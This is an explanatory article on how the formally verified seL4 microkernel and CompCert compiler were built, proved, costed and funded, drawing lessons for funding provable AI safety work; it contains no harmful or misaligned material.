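# How the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler were funded, and what provable AI safety work could learn from it

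## What was proved, and who paid for it?

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, and CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language. Each comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer has checked step by step, that the software does what its written specification requires. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre for information and communications technology, started on seL4 in 2004 and finished the proof in 2009. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, built CompCert over roughly the same years and first released it in 2008.

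For most of that time neither group had a product, and public money funded the work. Provable AI safety, which tries to prove that an AI system or the software around it stays within a stated specification, would probably also need years of paid work before it produced a usable theorem. seL4 and CompCert are two cases in which funders supported such work to completion.

### Kernels, compilers and specifications

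The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the minimum. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) describes it as offering only basic mechanisms: regions of memory, threads of execution and a way to pass messages. It has no file system, for example, so programs without special privileges have to supply one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues put the kernel's size at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler in *seL4*, their 2010 account of the proof. They thought full proofs were feasible for programs of about 10,000 lines of C.

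A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which the processor runs. It can silently turn a correct source program into faulty machine code. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found numerous bugs in every compiler they examined, open-source and commercial. Ordinary testing limits the harm for most software, but some makers of safety-critical software also switch off all the compiler's optimisations and review the generated assembly code by hand, according to *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009). A verified compiler has a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

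A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and functional correctness is the property that the program does exactly that, whatever the input. Klein and colleagues use a fragment of C to show why testing cannot establish it:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Suppose the specification is that, for any two integers x and y, the fragment runs without error and sets z to the smaller number divided by the larger, rounded to a whole number. Two tests, one with x=4 and y=2 and the other with x=8 and y=16, together run every line and take both branches, and both pass. But the program divides by zero in the first branch when x=−1 and y=0, and in the second when x=0 and y=−1.

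A proof must cover every input. For the first branch, whoever writes the proof must show that y is never zero when x is less than y. That is false, so the proof fails. If the programmer adds a check for a zero divisor, the proof still fails, now on a case that Klein and colleagues leave out of their example. With 32-bit integers, x=−2,147,483,648 and y=−1 give a quotient one larger than the biggest number that z can hold, and the C standard does not define the result. The programmer can handle that case too, or narrow the specification to exclude it. The proof then succeeds, and the fragment never fails on an input within the specification.

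Proofs about real programs are far too long to check reliably by hand, so both teams wrote theirs in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, and Leroy used Coq, now called Rocq. A Coq user has to find the argument and enter it as short commands that break a goal into smaller goals or prove it directly. Coq assembles a complete proof from these commands, and a small separate checker checks it again.

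### The seL4 theorem

The seL4 team described the kernel three times, in increasing detail, and proved that the descriptions agree. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the scheduler, which chooses which thread runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. In the executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, it searches queues of waiting threads from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search with pointers and linked lists laid out for speed.

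The relation between these versions is refinement, meaning that the less detailed version allows everything the more detailed one can do. For example, a scheduler that always runs the most urgent thread refines a specification that allows any ready thread to run. To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team used forward simulation. They defined a relation R between the states of the detailed version and those of the abstract one. They then showed that whenever R links s to σ and the detailed version can step from s to s′, the abstract version can step from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′. So if the two versions start in linked states, the abstract version can match every run of the detailed one, with R linking their states after each step.

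The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C implementation refines an executable specification, and that the executable specification refines an abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification, which makes it functionally correct. The proof models user programs as arbitrary changes to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones. It follows that no input can make the kernel overflow a buffer, follow a null pointer or run injected code, and that every kernel call terminates.

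The proof by Klein and colleagues assumes that GCC, the ordinary C compiler they used, translates correctly, and that the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code behave as intended. It covers some 7,500 lines of C running on a single processor, with only an informal argument for one part of how the kernel manages its own memory. Klein and colleagues also said that functional correctness does not make seL4 secure for every purpose, since information can leak through channels too subtle for the model to capture. Heiser and colleagues report that by 2020 the team had proved that the machine code from GCC has the same meaning as the C source, so nobody needs to trust the compiler any more. Timing leaks and the version for several processors were still open problems.

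### The CompCert theorem

CompCert fills the kind of gap that GCC left in the first seL4 proof, and Klein and colleagues mention Leroy's compiler as one way to close it. Leroy's theorem concerns observable behaviour: whether a program ends, runs for ever or "goes wrong" (performs an operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array), together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Let S be a source program, C the compiled code, and S ⇓ B the statement that S runs with behaviour B. Then, for every S and C and every B that is not a case of going wrong:

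Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B

If CompCert accepts a program that has no run-time errors, the compiled code does what the source does. The theorem does not cover a program that writes outside an array, for example. CompCert may also refuse to compile a program, and Leroy points out that a compiler that refused every program would count as verified, though useless.

C leaves some choices open. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. C allows the output to be either "fg" or "gf". CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program prints "gf". The theorem holds because C permits this output.

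The compiler works as a chain of small translations, called passes. In 2009 it had 14 of them, going through eight intermediate languages. Leroy's group proved that each pass preserves meaning and then joined the proofs. Joining them is the easy part, because if one pass preserves meaning from S to an intermediate program and the next preserves it from there to C, the two together preserve it from S to C. In places the group verified a checker instead of the translation. For example, an unverified procedure decides which values go into the processor's few registers, and a small verified program then checks the result. If the check fails, compilation stops.

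Leroy lists what a user must still trust, including Coq itself, which worried him least, and the tools that turn the Coq definitions into a program that runs. The parser, the assembler and the linker had no proof in 2009, though a verified parser was added in May 2014, according to the CompCert project's news list. In his view the most delicate item is the formal definition of C and of the processor's assembly language, because if it contained a mistake, the proof could be correct but apply to the wrong language.

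### Why an unfinished proof had little to offer a buyer

A kernel proof that is 90% complete gives less than 90% of the guarantee, because a kernel's functions share memory. For example, the scheduler relies on its list of waiting threads being intact, and any function that writes through a pointer could damage that list. The seL4 team therefore had to prove that no function in the kernel does so. Until this is proved for every function, nothing that relies on the list is proved either.

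The team measured its progress by counting "sorries", theorems that had been stated and assumed but not yet fully proved. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, the team stated hundreds of theorems this way at the start so that people could work on the proofs in parallel. The Foundation concedes that the measure was imperfect, since the count could rise during steady progress, for instance when the team discovered a new property it had to prove. An outsider could not easily have told whether a rising count meant progress or trouble. The count reached zero on 29 July 2009.

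The last step of the proof, from the executable specification to the C code, uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis (automatic inspection of the code) had caught only 16 of them. Most of the 160 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. A customer who had taken the kernel after the first refinement proof would have received the other 144 bugs.

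Partly finished proofs still had some value. Klein and colleagues claimed that the first refinement proof alone gave stronger assurance of a kernel's design than anyone had shown for another general-purpose kernel. That matters to researchers and designers, but a manufacturer ships the C code, which the first proof did not cover. CompCert was easier to release with some parts unproved, because the proof of each pass does not depend on the others. Leroy's group could release a compiler whose parser had no proof. Even so, a bug in any unproved pass spoils the output of the proved ones.

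### The four payers

The Australian government paid for the seL4 proof through NICTA. Klein and colleagues credit the communications department and the Australian Research Council, which funded NICTA under a programme for a national centre of excellence. The funding was a block grant, which NICTA could spend on its own research priorities. The French state paid for CompCert by employing Leroy in a permanent research post at Inria and by adding a grant from its research agency, the Agence Nationale de la Recherche.

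The other two payers came in after the first proofs existed. AbsInt, a private company in Saarbrücken that makes analysis tools for safety-critical software, sells CompCert licences and support under an agreement with Inria. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. DARPA's *HACMS* describes its best-known test, in which hired hackers failed to break out of one isolated part of a helicopter's software during flight. The seL4 researchers worked on the programme under the name Trustworthy Systems, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* dates it from August 2012 to April 2017. DARPA's money paid for new proofs, but it came three years after the sorry count had reached zero.

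Sources differ on a few dates in this history, mostly because a decision, a legal change and a practical start fell in different years. *AI@NICTA*, by Barnes, Baumgartner and colleagues, who worked at NICTA, dates the centre's establishment to 2002, while Computerworld reported that its chief executive took up the post on 15 May 2003. The earlier year is the better founding date. For CompCert, AbsInt's *A compiler to be trusted* (2022) gives 2005 as the start, although Leroy wrote in 2009 of five years' work.

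The Australian government announced on 28 August 2015 that NICTA would join a unit of CSIRO, the national science agency, to form Data61 (GovTechReview, *CSIRO Digital Productivity and NICTA to merge*, 2015). CSIRO (2016) dates the integration to 1 July 2016, the day after NICTA's federal funding ended, and the CSIRO Staff Association published *Data61 transfer complete* (2016) on 11 August. The Australian Government's *National ICT Australia Limited* still lists NICTA as a separate legal entity under CSIRO's control. AbsInt and Inria agreed the CompCert licence in June 2014, and AbsInt (2015) launched the product on 12 September 2015.

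| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Australia establishes NICTA | Barnes and colleagues |
| 2004 | Work on the seL4 proof begins | seL4 Foundation |
| 2005 | CompCert begins | AbsInt |
| March 2008 | First public release of CompCert | CompCert |
| 29 July 2009 | The seL4 team removes the last sorry | seL4 Foundation |
| August 2012 | HACMS begins | Trustworthy Systems |
| June 2014 | Inria and AbsInt agree a licence | CompCert |
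| 29 July 2014 | seL4's code and proofs become open source | seL4 Foundation |
| 28 August 2015 | The government announces Data61 | GovTechReview |
| 12 September 2015 | AbsInt puts CompCert on sale | AbsInt |
| 30 June 2016 | NICTA's federal funding ends | Australian Government |
| 1 July 2016 | NICTA's integration into Data61 takes effect | CSIRO |
| August 2016 | Staff transfer to Data61 complete | CSIRO Staff Association |
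| April 2017 | HACMS ends | Trustworthy Systems |
| 7 April 2020 | The seL4 Foundation starts, with Data61, UNSW Sydney and four companies as founding members | seL4 Foundation |
| 2021 | The core seL4 team divides among UNSW Sydney and the companies Proofcraft and Kry10 | seL4 Foundation |
| May 2022 | CompCert's developers receive the ACM Software System Award | CompCert |
| March 2026 | CompCert qualifies for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 airliner | CompCert |

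## What did the proofs cost, and when did they become useful?

The seL4 team spent about 23 person-years on its kernel and the first proof, where a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. Leroy's group had spent about four person-years on CompCert by 2011. The seL4 team estimated that nearly two-thirds of its effort went into tools and experience that a second project would not need to develop again.

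### Where seL4's person-years went

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years. About 2 person-years of this went into the Haskell prototype. Writing the C took only 2 person-months, because the prototype had already settled the design. SLOCCount, which estimates the usual effort to write a program from its length, gives 4 person-years for the kernel, so the prototype seems to have saved work apart from its use in the proof.

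The proof took another 20.5 person-years. The team spent 9 of those on proof tools, libraries and formal models of programming languages, which a later project could reuse. The two specifications took 7 person-months. The remaining 11 person-years went into proofs about seL4 itself, with 8 spent linking the abstract specification to the executable one and 3 linking the executable one to the C code.

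The link between the two specifications took more effort because the team proved most of the kernel's invariants there. An invariant is a property that must hold every time the kernel finishes a call, for example that the scheduler's list of threads is intact. Proving invariants took 80% of the effort on this link, and showing that the two specifications match took 20%. The team behind UCLA Secure Unix, a verification project of the 1970s, also found that invariants took most of the effort. It finished only 20% of its implementation proofs after 5 person-years.

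The main work on seL4 ran from April 2005 to July 2009, after a pilot project. Spread over those 51 months, 22.7 person-years comes to a little over five people working full time.

Many accounts give 25 py instead. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* uses that figure for design, documentation, code and proof together. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains that the figure includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. That dropped work comes to about 2 py if the 25 py cover the kernel's design as well as its proof, or closer to 4 or 5 py if they cover the proof alone, as Klein's wording suggests. Toby Murray (2015), one of the 2014 paper's authors, told the seL4 mailing list to treat the paper's figures as authoritative. Even those are rough for the years before 2009, since the team recorded weekly hours only for some of the later proofs.

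### Later proofs and upkeep

The functional correctness proof greatly reduced the work needed for some later proofs. If refinement preserves a property, the team can prove it for the short abstract specification, and it then holds for the C code too. Proving integrity this way, meaning that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof about the code would have taken ten times as long.

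Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months (pm). Refinement does not preserve confidentiality automatically, because the abstract specification leaves some choices open, and the code could make those choices based on a secret. The team had to remove the open choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 pm. Changing the scheduler, whose decisions could leak information, took 1.8 pm, and the confidentiality proofs took 20.4 pm. The team had done most of the initial work by November 2011 and finished a year later.

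It also proved a hand-tuned message-passing routine (5 person-months), the translation to machine code (2 person-years) and a link to a language that describes how a system is set up on the kernel (2 person-years). Together with the security proofs, this work took about 8.5 person-years on top of the original 22.7.

A proof also has to change when the code does. Klein and colleagues could not give a general price for this, but they describe several cases:

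- For small optimisations that took a day to write, one person needed two or three days to redo the proof.
- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and code, and less than a person-week to prove.
- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several pm to build and 1.5 to 2 py to verify, about 32% of the time the team had spent on verification up to then.
- A faster way to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code but broke properties that the rest of the kernel relied on. Repairing the proof took about 1 py.

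The last case shows that the effort needed to prove a change depends more on how many invariants it disturbs than on its length. A later redesign of the scheduler, which makes the kernel respond to interrupts more predictably, took 9 person-months to prove.

Proof work affected what the developers could ship. They tried changes in a separate experimental version and moved them into the main kernel only after talking to the people who would have to redo the proofs. In 2014 their fastest unverified version passed a message in 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the verified one. But the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

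The seL4 proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 in the 2014 paper. Klein, Andronick and colleagues put it at over 600,000 in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* and describe continual updates for new features and processors. If funding had stopped in July 2009, the proof would have covered a kernel that its developers were already changing.

### CompCert's effort

Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reported 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years of effort for CompCert. The CompCert website names Leroy as lead developer and lists six others, but some of them may not have contributed to those 4 person-years. A French prize for the project in 2011 went to four people, which is probably closer to the team's size at the time.

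| | seL4, first proof | CompCert, by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof script | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Effort on the proof | 20.5 py | 4 py |
| Lines per py | about 9,800 | 12,500 |
| Source | Klein and colleagues; Trustworthy Systems | Leroy |

The two teams wrote proofs at roughly similar speeds, so CompCert took less work mainly because its proof was a quarter the size of seL4's. The comparison is rough because Isabelle and Coq need different amounts of text for the same argument, and the Coq files also contain the verified parts of the compiler.

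The structure of the software may partly explain the difference. Klein and colleagues found that effort on the seL4 proofs rose in proportion to proof length, and that proof length rose with the square of the size of the statement proved. A wider study of Isabelle proofs, which they cite, found the square pattern in only about 50 of some 200 cases, though the best fits were mostly software proofs. If the pattern also holds for Coq, CompCert benefited from having separate passes, each with its own smaller theorem, whereas seL4's invariants spanned the whole kernel.

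CompCert needed upkeep too. According to the news list on the CompCert site, the only change in version 1.4.1, released in June 2009, was support for a newer version of the Coq proof assistant. The project was still adapting the compiler to new releases of the proof assistant in February 2026.

### Cost per line

Published figures for the cost of seL4 range from $127 to $700 per line of code. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes and the person-year cost used to calculate it.

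| Cost per line | Work counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about $700 | 25 py, the whole project | Klein |
| under $350 | 12 py on the kernel proof, without tools | Klein |
| $362 | 22.7 py, with tools and kernel design | Klein and colleagues, 2014 |
| about $230 | repeat in 8 to 10 py | Klein |
| $127 | repeat in 8 py | Klein and colleagues, 2014 |

The 2014 paper's figure of $362 a line for seL4 covers all 22.7 person-years of work, including 9 on tools. At the same rate, the work without the tools comes to about $220 a line. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post by Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, draws on that paper but gives the common summary that seL4 cost less than $400 a line with the tools left out.

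The fall from $700 to $362 a line is also less impressive than it looks, because it came mostly from a lower price per person-year. The number of person-years fell by 9%, while the price of each fell by over 40%, from $28 a line in Klein's figure to $16 in the 2014 one. If both calculations used the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, Klein priced a person-year at about $244,000 and the 2014 paper at about $139,000.

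Jack Ganssle independently estimated the cost per line in *Getting it Right*, an October 2009 column for embedded-systems engineers. He multiplied 25 to 30 person-years by $200,000 each, including overheads, and divided by the 7,500 verified lines. His result was about $700 a line, though the top of his range gives $800. He put ordinary firmware at $20 to $40 a line, and so judged the verification to be about twenty times as expensive as writing the code.

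The seL4 team preferred to compare its costs with those of security certification. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has seven levels, and the team quoted a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the sixth. Even Ganssle's figure of $800 a line is lower. But the rule of thumb seems to come from one company, Green Hills, which makes a competing kernel. Ganssle and microkerneldude both trace it there. As Heiser reports it, the Green Hills estimate covered design, testing, evaluation and certification, whereas the seL4 figures include no evaluation by an outside body.

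Klein conceded that the comparison was "not entirely fair", because certification is mostly about security properties and proof is only one part of the process. He argued that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as any one security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. That defence is reasonable, but the size of the saving remains uncertain. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) was less cautious. It was written for NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics, which was then planning to put seL4 into products. It compared $362 plus $78 for the security proofs with the $1,000, and concluded that affordability was no longer a barrier.

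Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that verified software costs about twice as much as software of normal industrial quality. That ratio compares 8 person-years for a repeat of the work with SLOCCount's estimate of 4 person-years for ordinary development. The first proof took nearly six times SLOCCount's estimate.

The proof effort per line for one program can't safely be used to estimate the effort for a larger one. If effort grows with the square of size, a kernel twice as long would take twice as much effort per line to prove. The same caution applies to the figure for Cogent, a programming language that the seL4 group designed so that a compiler could generate part of the proof. On his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser reported 0.6 person-years per thousand lines for part of a file system written in Cogent, against 1.4 for seL4. The proved part was only about 500 lines long, and he warned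 against reading too much into the result.

### The first proof and a repeat

Klein and colleagues thought that a similar kernel would take 8 py with the same method: 2 py for the kernel and 6 py for the proof. Klein allowed 8 to 10 py, and Trustworthy Systems said less than 10 py. These are the team's own forecasts, and they assume that people write the proof by hand. At Ganssle's $200,000 for a person-year, the comparison looks like this:

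| | First proof | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel design and code | 2.2 py | 2 py |
| Tools, libraries and language models | 9 py | none |
| Specifications and kernel-specific proofs | 11.5 py | 6 py |
| Total effort | 22.7 py | 8 py |
| Total cost | $4.54 million | $1.6 million |

The difference is 14.7 py, or $2.94 million, which is 65% of the cost of the first proof. Tools account for 9 py of it. Almost all the rest comes from practice, since the team expected the kernel-specific work to take only about half as long the next time. The highest estimates, 25 py for the first proof and 10 py for a repeat, give nearly the same difference, $3 million.

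A commercial customer would have had little reason to pay that $3 million rather than wait for another buyer to go first. The team published its methods, so the next buyer could have had a similar kernel verified for about a third of the price.

The first customer for seL4 would have taken a risk, even though $4.54 million was well below the cost of the traditional route. At $1,000 a line, that route would have cost about $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size, according to Trustworthy Systems. But in 2005 nobody knew that the proof would succeed, and no team had yet completed one of this kind for a general-purpose kernel. If success was worth $8.7 million to a buyer and failure was worth nothing, the buyer would have needed to put the chance of success above 52% to break even. The buyer would also have waited more than four years and then paid separately for any certificate.

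### Years from start to payoff

CompCert developer Sandrine Blazy said the project had started about 19 years earlier in an interview for the ETAPS software conferences, where she was an invited speaker in 2024. This supports the 2005 starting date.

| Milestone | seL4 | Years from start | CompCert | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2004 | 0 | 2005 | 0 |
| Theorem complete | July 2009 | 5 | by March 2008 | 3 |
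| Outside use | by August 2012 | 8 | by February 2012 | 7 |
| Contract or licence | by August 2012 | 8 | June 2014 | 9 |
| Product on sale | | | September 2015 | 10 |
| First certification credit | | | March 2026 | 21 |

Some of these events may have happened earlier than the dates given. CompCert's theorem may have been complete before the first public release, and anyone could have tried the compiler from then on. The earliest dated application is in a February 2012 paper on compiling flight-control software with CompCert. For seL4, the 2012 date is the start of DARPA's HACMS programme, and smaller contracts may have come earlier. Students at NICTA had run the kernel before 2009, but they were inside the organisation that built it.

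Commercial use came even later. In July 2014, five years after the seL4 proof, Potts and colleagues described a military drone being developed on seL4 with DARPA funding, but General Dynamics was still only planning to use the kernel in products. It took 18 years from CompCert's first public release before a manufacturer could count the compiler's proof towards certifying an aircraft computer.

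## How did NICTA fund a kernel proof that had no customer?

NICTA paid for the seL4 proof out of a block grant that the Australian government had created for a much broader purpose. In 2000 an advisory council to the prime minister reported that the public sector was investing far too little in long-term research on information and communications technology (ICT), and it thought existing grant schemes could not correct this. The federal communications department (DCITA) made the same argument in its 2006 *Submission to the Productivity Commission Research Study*. It pointed out that five of the ten Cooperative Research Centres (publicly funded partnerships) working on ICT closed in June 2006 because they had lost in the 2004 funding round. The department argued that competitive rounds "tend to reinforce existing research trajectories", which makes it hard to build up a weak field.

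NICTA was part of a federal innovation plan called Backing Australia's Ability, and the government chose its hosts from competing bids. *Design for the Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Centre of Excellence* quotes a promise to raise Australia's ability to "create and commercialise" ICT, from the press release of 22 May 2002 that named the winner. NICTA therefore had a commercial task as well as a research one from the beginning.

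### The money

The communications department and the Australian Research Council, which awards grants to university researchers, promised NICTA A$129.5 million over five years. The founding members, which were the Australian National University, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and the governments of New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), added A$100 million, according to IT World Canada. The Research Council put its share for 2003 at $9.2 million in an answer printed in the Australian Senate's *Questions on Notice*. By 2014 the two federal funders were paying equal shares.

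The government extended the grant early. iTnews' *Feds to dump $308M into IT* reported a second package in 2004 that gave NICTA $251 million. A new five-year agreement brought the federal total to A$380 million for the ten years to June 2011. The four-year agreement that followed provided $45.1 million and $42.9 million in its last two years, according to ACT Hansard (2013), the ACT parliament's record. Kate Lundy, a former minister, estimated the funding for 2002 to 2015 at $564.5 million, as quoted by the technology news site Delimiter.

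| Federal agreement | Total | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, five years | A$129.5 million | A$26 million | Australian Senate |
| Second, five years to June 2011 | A$251 million | A$50 million | iTnews |
| Third, four years to June 2015 | about A$185 million | A$46 million | Delimiter, less the first ten years |

The last row assumes that Lundy counted only federal money. The two yearly sums in the ACT record fit that reading.

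Other income was smaller. Contracts brought in $5 million in 2012, about 7% of that year's revenue, according to iTnews' *NICTA quadruples research service contracts*. This implies total revenue of about $70 million, of which some $20 million would have come from the states, the universities and other sources. The ACT had paid $26.35 million by 2012 and promised another $12 million over four years (GovTechReview, *ACT government throws NICTA a $12m research line*, 2012). NICTA said it had five laboratories and over 700 people in a press release published by Sirca (2013).

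### From the grant to L4.verified

Heiser started his operating-systems programme at NICTA in 2003, according to his blog (microkerneldude, *OK Labs Story (8)* and the posts leading up to it). The history of kernel verification was discouraging at the time. Heiser reviewed the earlier attempts in *Operating System Verification for Real Use* (2008), a talk from the year before the proof was finished. The developers of PSOS, a secure operating system, worked from 1973 to 1983 and completed no proof about their code. A 1987 project called KIT did finish, but its kernel had only about 100 lines of assembly and ran on an idealised machine.

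The group began with a one-year pilot. Gerwin Klein, a recent NICTA recruit, led the verification work. Heiser wanted at least one person who understood both the kernel and the proof but had nobody like that, so Klein spent a year training a strong systems programmer with a talent for mathematics. The pilot also gave the group an idea of the total effort needed. Heiser says the approach "seemed to work" and a three-year main project, L4.verified, followed. He does not say who at NICTA approved it.

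Klein built a team of up to ten people in two cities. Kevin Elphinstone, a recent recruit to UNSW, led a smaller team that designed the kernel. Heiser named 17 people across the two projects in a 2008 talk. His *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* (2009) lists 23, including himself and people who had left. Neither list separates PhD students from staff. Williamson's 2014 submission for NICTA, *Boosting the Commercial Returns on Research*, describes PhD students there working alongside staff on team projects and dealing with commercial customers.

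NICTA sometimes asked outsiders to judge its research groups. Williamson mentions that international assessors reviewed the machine-learning group in July 2014, but that was a different group, five years after the proof, so the review is weak evidence of how NICTA judged L4.verified along the way. Besides its count of unproved theorems, the L4.verified team had other figures it could show a reviewer. By July 2008 it had 100,000 lines of proof linking the two specifications, and it expected the link to the C code to need another 80,000. The work had led to 109 changes to the Haskell prototype and 132 to the abstract specification. By the end, verification had exposed about 150 bugs in the design and another 150 in the specification, in addition to those in the C code.

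The project ran late. The main work began in April 2005, so a three-year project would have ended in April 2008. In July 2008 Heiser expected the last proof by December, but the team finished it in July 2009. He estimated that the kernel and the proof together would cost A$4–5 million up to December 2008. A year later he put the cost of L4.verified at $6 million. If a grant had paid for three years, the money would probably have run out with only the first refinement proof complete.

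NICTA could absorb the delay because it had federal money until June 2011, and $6 million was only about 3% of five years of its average government funding. The size of the budget mattered as much as its flexibility, since a small institute with a block grant could not have paid ten people for an extra year so easily.

Australia had competitive grants large enough to fund the proof. In 2002 the Research Council ran a competition for new research centres, and the eight winners received between $9.5 million and $14 million each over five years. Any of these awards would have covered L4.verified, including its delay. But 56 groups had applied, so only one in seven won. The competition was also limited to four priority areas, of which "complex/intelligent systems" was the closest to kernel verification. The assessors also scored applicants' track records, and a group that was still training its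 first bilingual programmer might have scored poorly.

Heiser's economic case for the work depended on a buyer who did not yet exist. In 2008 he put the traditional cost of high-level security certification at US$10,000 a line, ten times the rule of thumb his group later quoted, or US$100 million for a kernel of this kind. Even with the larger figure, he listed convincing the authorities that verification was better as a remaining challenge.

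### The older kernel

NICTA did have a customer for a different kernel. In May 2004 a lawyer from Qualcomm, an American maker of mobile phone chips, called Heiser about the licence for his group's version of L4, a family of small, fast microkernels. The group had adapted a German version for devices with little memory and released the code under a BSD licence, which lets anyone use it in a product without paying.

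Qualcomm needed L4 because its modem software had grown to millions of lines with no memory protection, so a fault in one part could corrupt any other. It also wanted to sell chips for phones that ran Linux, and to keep its own code separate from Linux for legal reasons. In September 2004 it signed a consulting contract, and the work grew to occupy about six full-time staff. The first phones with L4 went on sale in Japan in the second half of 2006.

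At first Qualcomm paid by the hour. One of NICTA's entrepreneurs-in-residence, whose job was to find research that could become a company, then negotiated a larger fixed annual fee. That contract made it possible to found Open Kernel Labs, and the engineers left NICTA to join it on 1 January 2007. An Australian venture-capital firm, an American one and the software company Citrix invested in the company.

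Heiser reported that the kernel was in 150 million devices in July 2008 and over 300 million in 2009, and Potts and colleagues reported that the group's earlier kernels were in more than 2 billion by 2014. But Qualcomm, which supplied most of the company's revenue, paid no royalties because it had received the code under the free licence. It paid only for the engineers' work.

Nothing in Heiser's accounts suggests that sales of the older kernel paid for the proof. Until the end of 2006, Qualcomm paid NICTA for work it had requested, and some of that money may have been left over for the group's other research. From 2007 the revenue belonged to Open Kernel Labs. NICTA negotiated rent and a share of the equity, but Heiser mentions no payment from the company towards L4.verified. The company did take up research time, because Heiser now spent half his time as its chief technology officer.

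He also estimated in 2008 that repeating the proof for the company's own commercial kernel would cost A$2 million. In 2014 he still described seL4 as the only kernel with a proof of its implementation, so it seems nobody took up the offer.

### Who owned seL4

When Open Kernel Labs left NICTA, NICTA gave the company all its rights in the existing kernel, most of which was already open source. It also gave the company an exclusive licence to seL4 and its proof, which were still in progress, with an option to buy them once the company reached certain investment milestones. NICTA had thus promised the result to one private company about two and a half years before the proof was finished. Heiser thought these terms were unreasonably good for the company. He saw NICTA as a young organisation that needed successes to show its funders, and founding companies counted as success.

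Heiser later called it a mistake to include seL4 in the deal. By the time the kernel was ready, Open Kernel Labs had built its products and its market on the older technology. In October 2009, three months after the proof, Heiser told board members that the whole market for this kind of phone software would never exceed $100 million a year. He recommended cars and high-security systems instead, and NICTA had designed seL4 for the latter. Heiser's posts are the main account of these events, and he had fallen out with the company's chief executive, who might well describe them differently.

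General Dynamics acquired Open Kernel Labs' rights in seL4 when it bought the company in 2012. Heiser does not say whether Open Kernel Labs had used its buy-out option, so it is unclear whether General Dynamics owned seL4 outright or held an exclusive licence. Either way, NICTA would almost certainly have needed General Dynamics' agreement to give the kernel away. General Dynamics closed the Sydney engineering office in February 2014, and the core engineers founded Cog Systems to resell and support the commercial kernel.

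seL4 became open source on 29 July 2014, five years to the day after the proof was finished. The kernel's licence was version 2 of the GNU General Public License, the one that Linux uses. Anyone may use the kernel, but a company that distributes a modified version has to publish its changes. Programs that run on top of the kernel are not affected. Heiser offered a different licence, for a fee, to companies that needed to keep changes to the kernel secret.

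His announcement does not explain why General Dynamics agreed, but a paper its engineers wrote with NICTA's researchers in the same month suggests a likely motive. In it, Potts and colleagues urged that critical systems be required to come with guarantees down to the machine code, and seL4 was then the only general-purpose kernel with such a proof. Regulators would find it easier to require this if seL4 was free. General Dynamics could still earn money from support and from the products it planned to build on seL4.

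### Did NICTA reward risk?

Heiser wrote in *A Story of Betrayal* (microkerneldude, 2022) that NICTA became a great organisation "after some false starts", and that it encouraged risk-taking and a long-term view. The post contrasts NICTA with CSIRO, which had by then abandoned his group, so he had reason to remember NICTA kindly. The history of L4.verified mostly supports him. NICTA backed a newly hired leader on a kind of project that nobody had completed before, and kept paying when it ran more than a year longer than planned.

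But in his 2008 talk, before the outcome was known, he said that a failed project costing millions "doesn't look good" and that "some careers were on the line". So NICTA was willing to fund a risky project, but the researchers did not expect it to forgive a failure.

In its 2006 submission, the communications department took a similar view of patience to Heiser's. It said NICTA had met all its milestones but the payoffs would take some time, and it warned against "unrealistic expectations about quick commercial returns". It argued that long-term funding lets an institute choose strategic projects with higher potential payoffs, and that internal competition for money helps keep quality high. The department was one of NICTA's two federal funders and had an interest in defending it, but the submission shows that a funder accepted slow returns in writing while the proof was under way.

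The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was less enthusiastic about commercial aims. In its 2007 report, as quoted in Lab Online's *Public support for science and innovation* (2007), it said that public money should mainly train skilled people and produce widely useful knowledge, and that the private sector was usually best placed to pay for commercialisation. By that standard, a published proof was a better use of NICTA's grant than a spin-out company.

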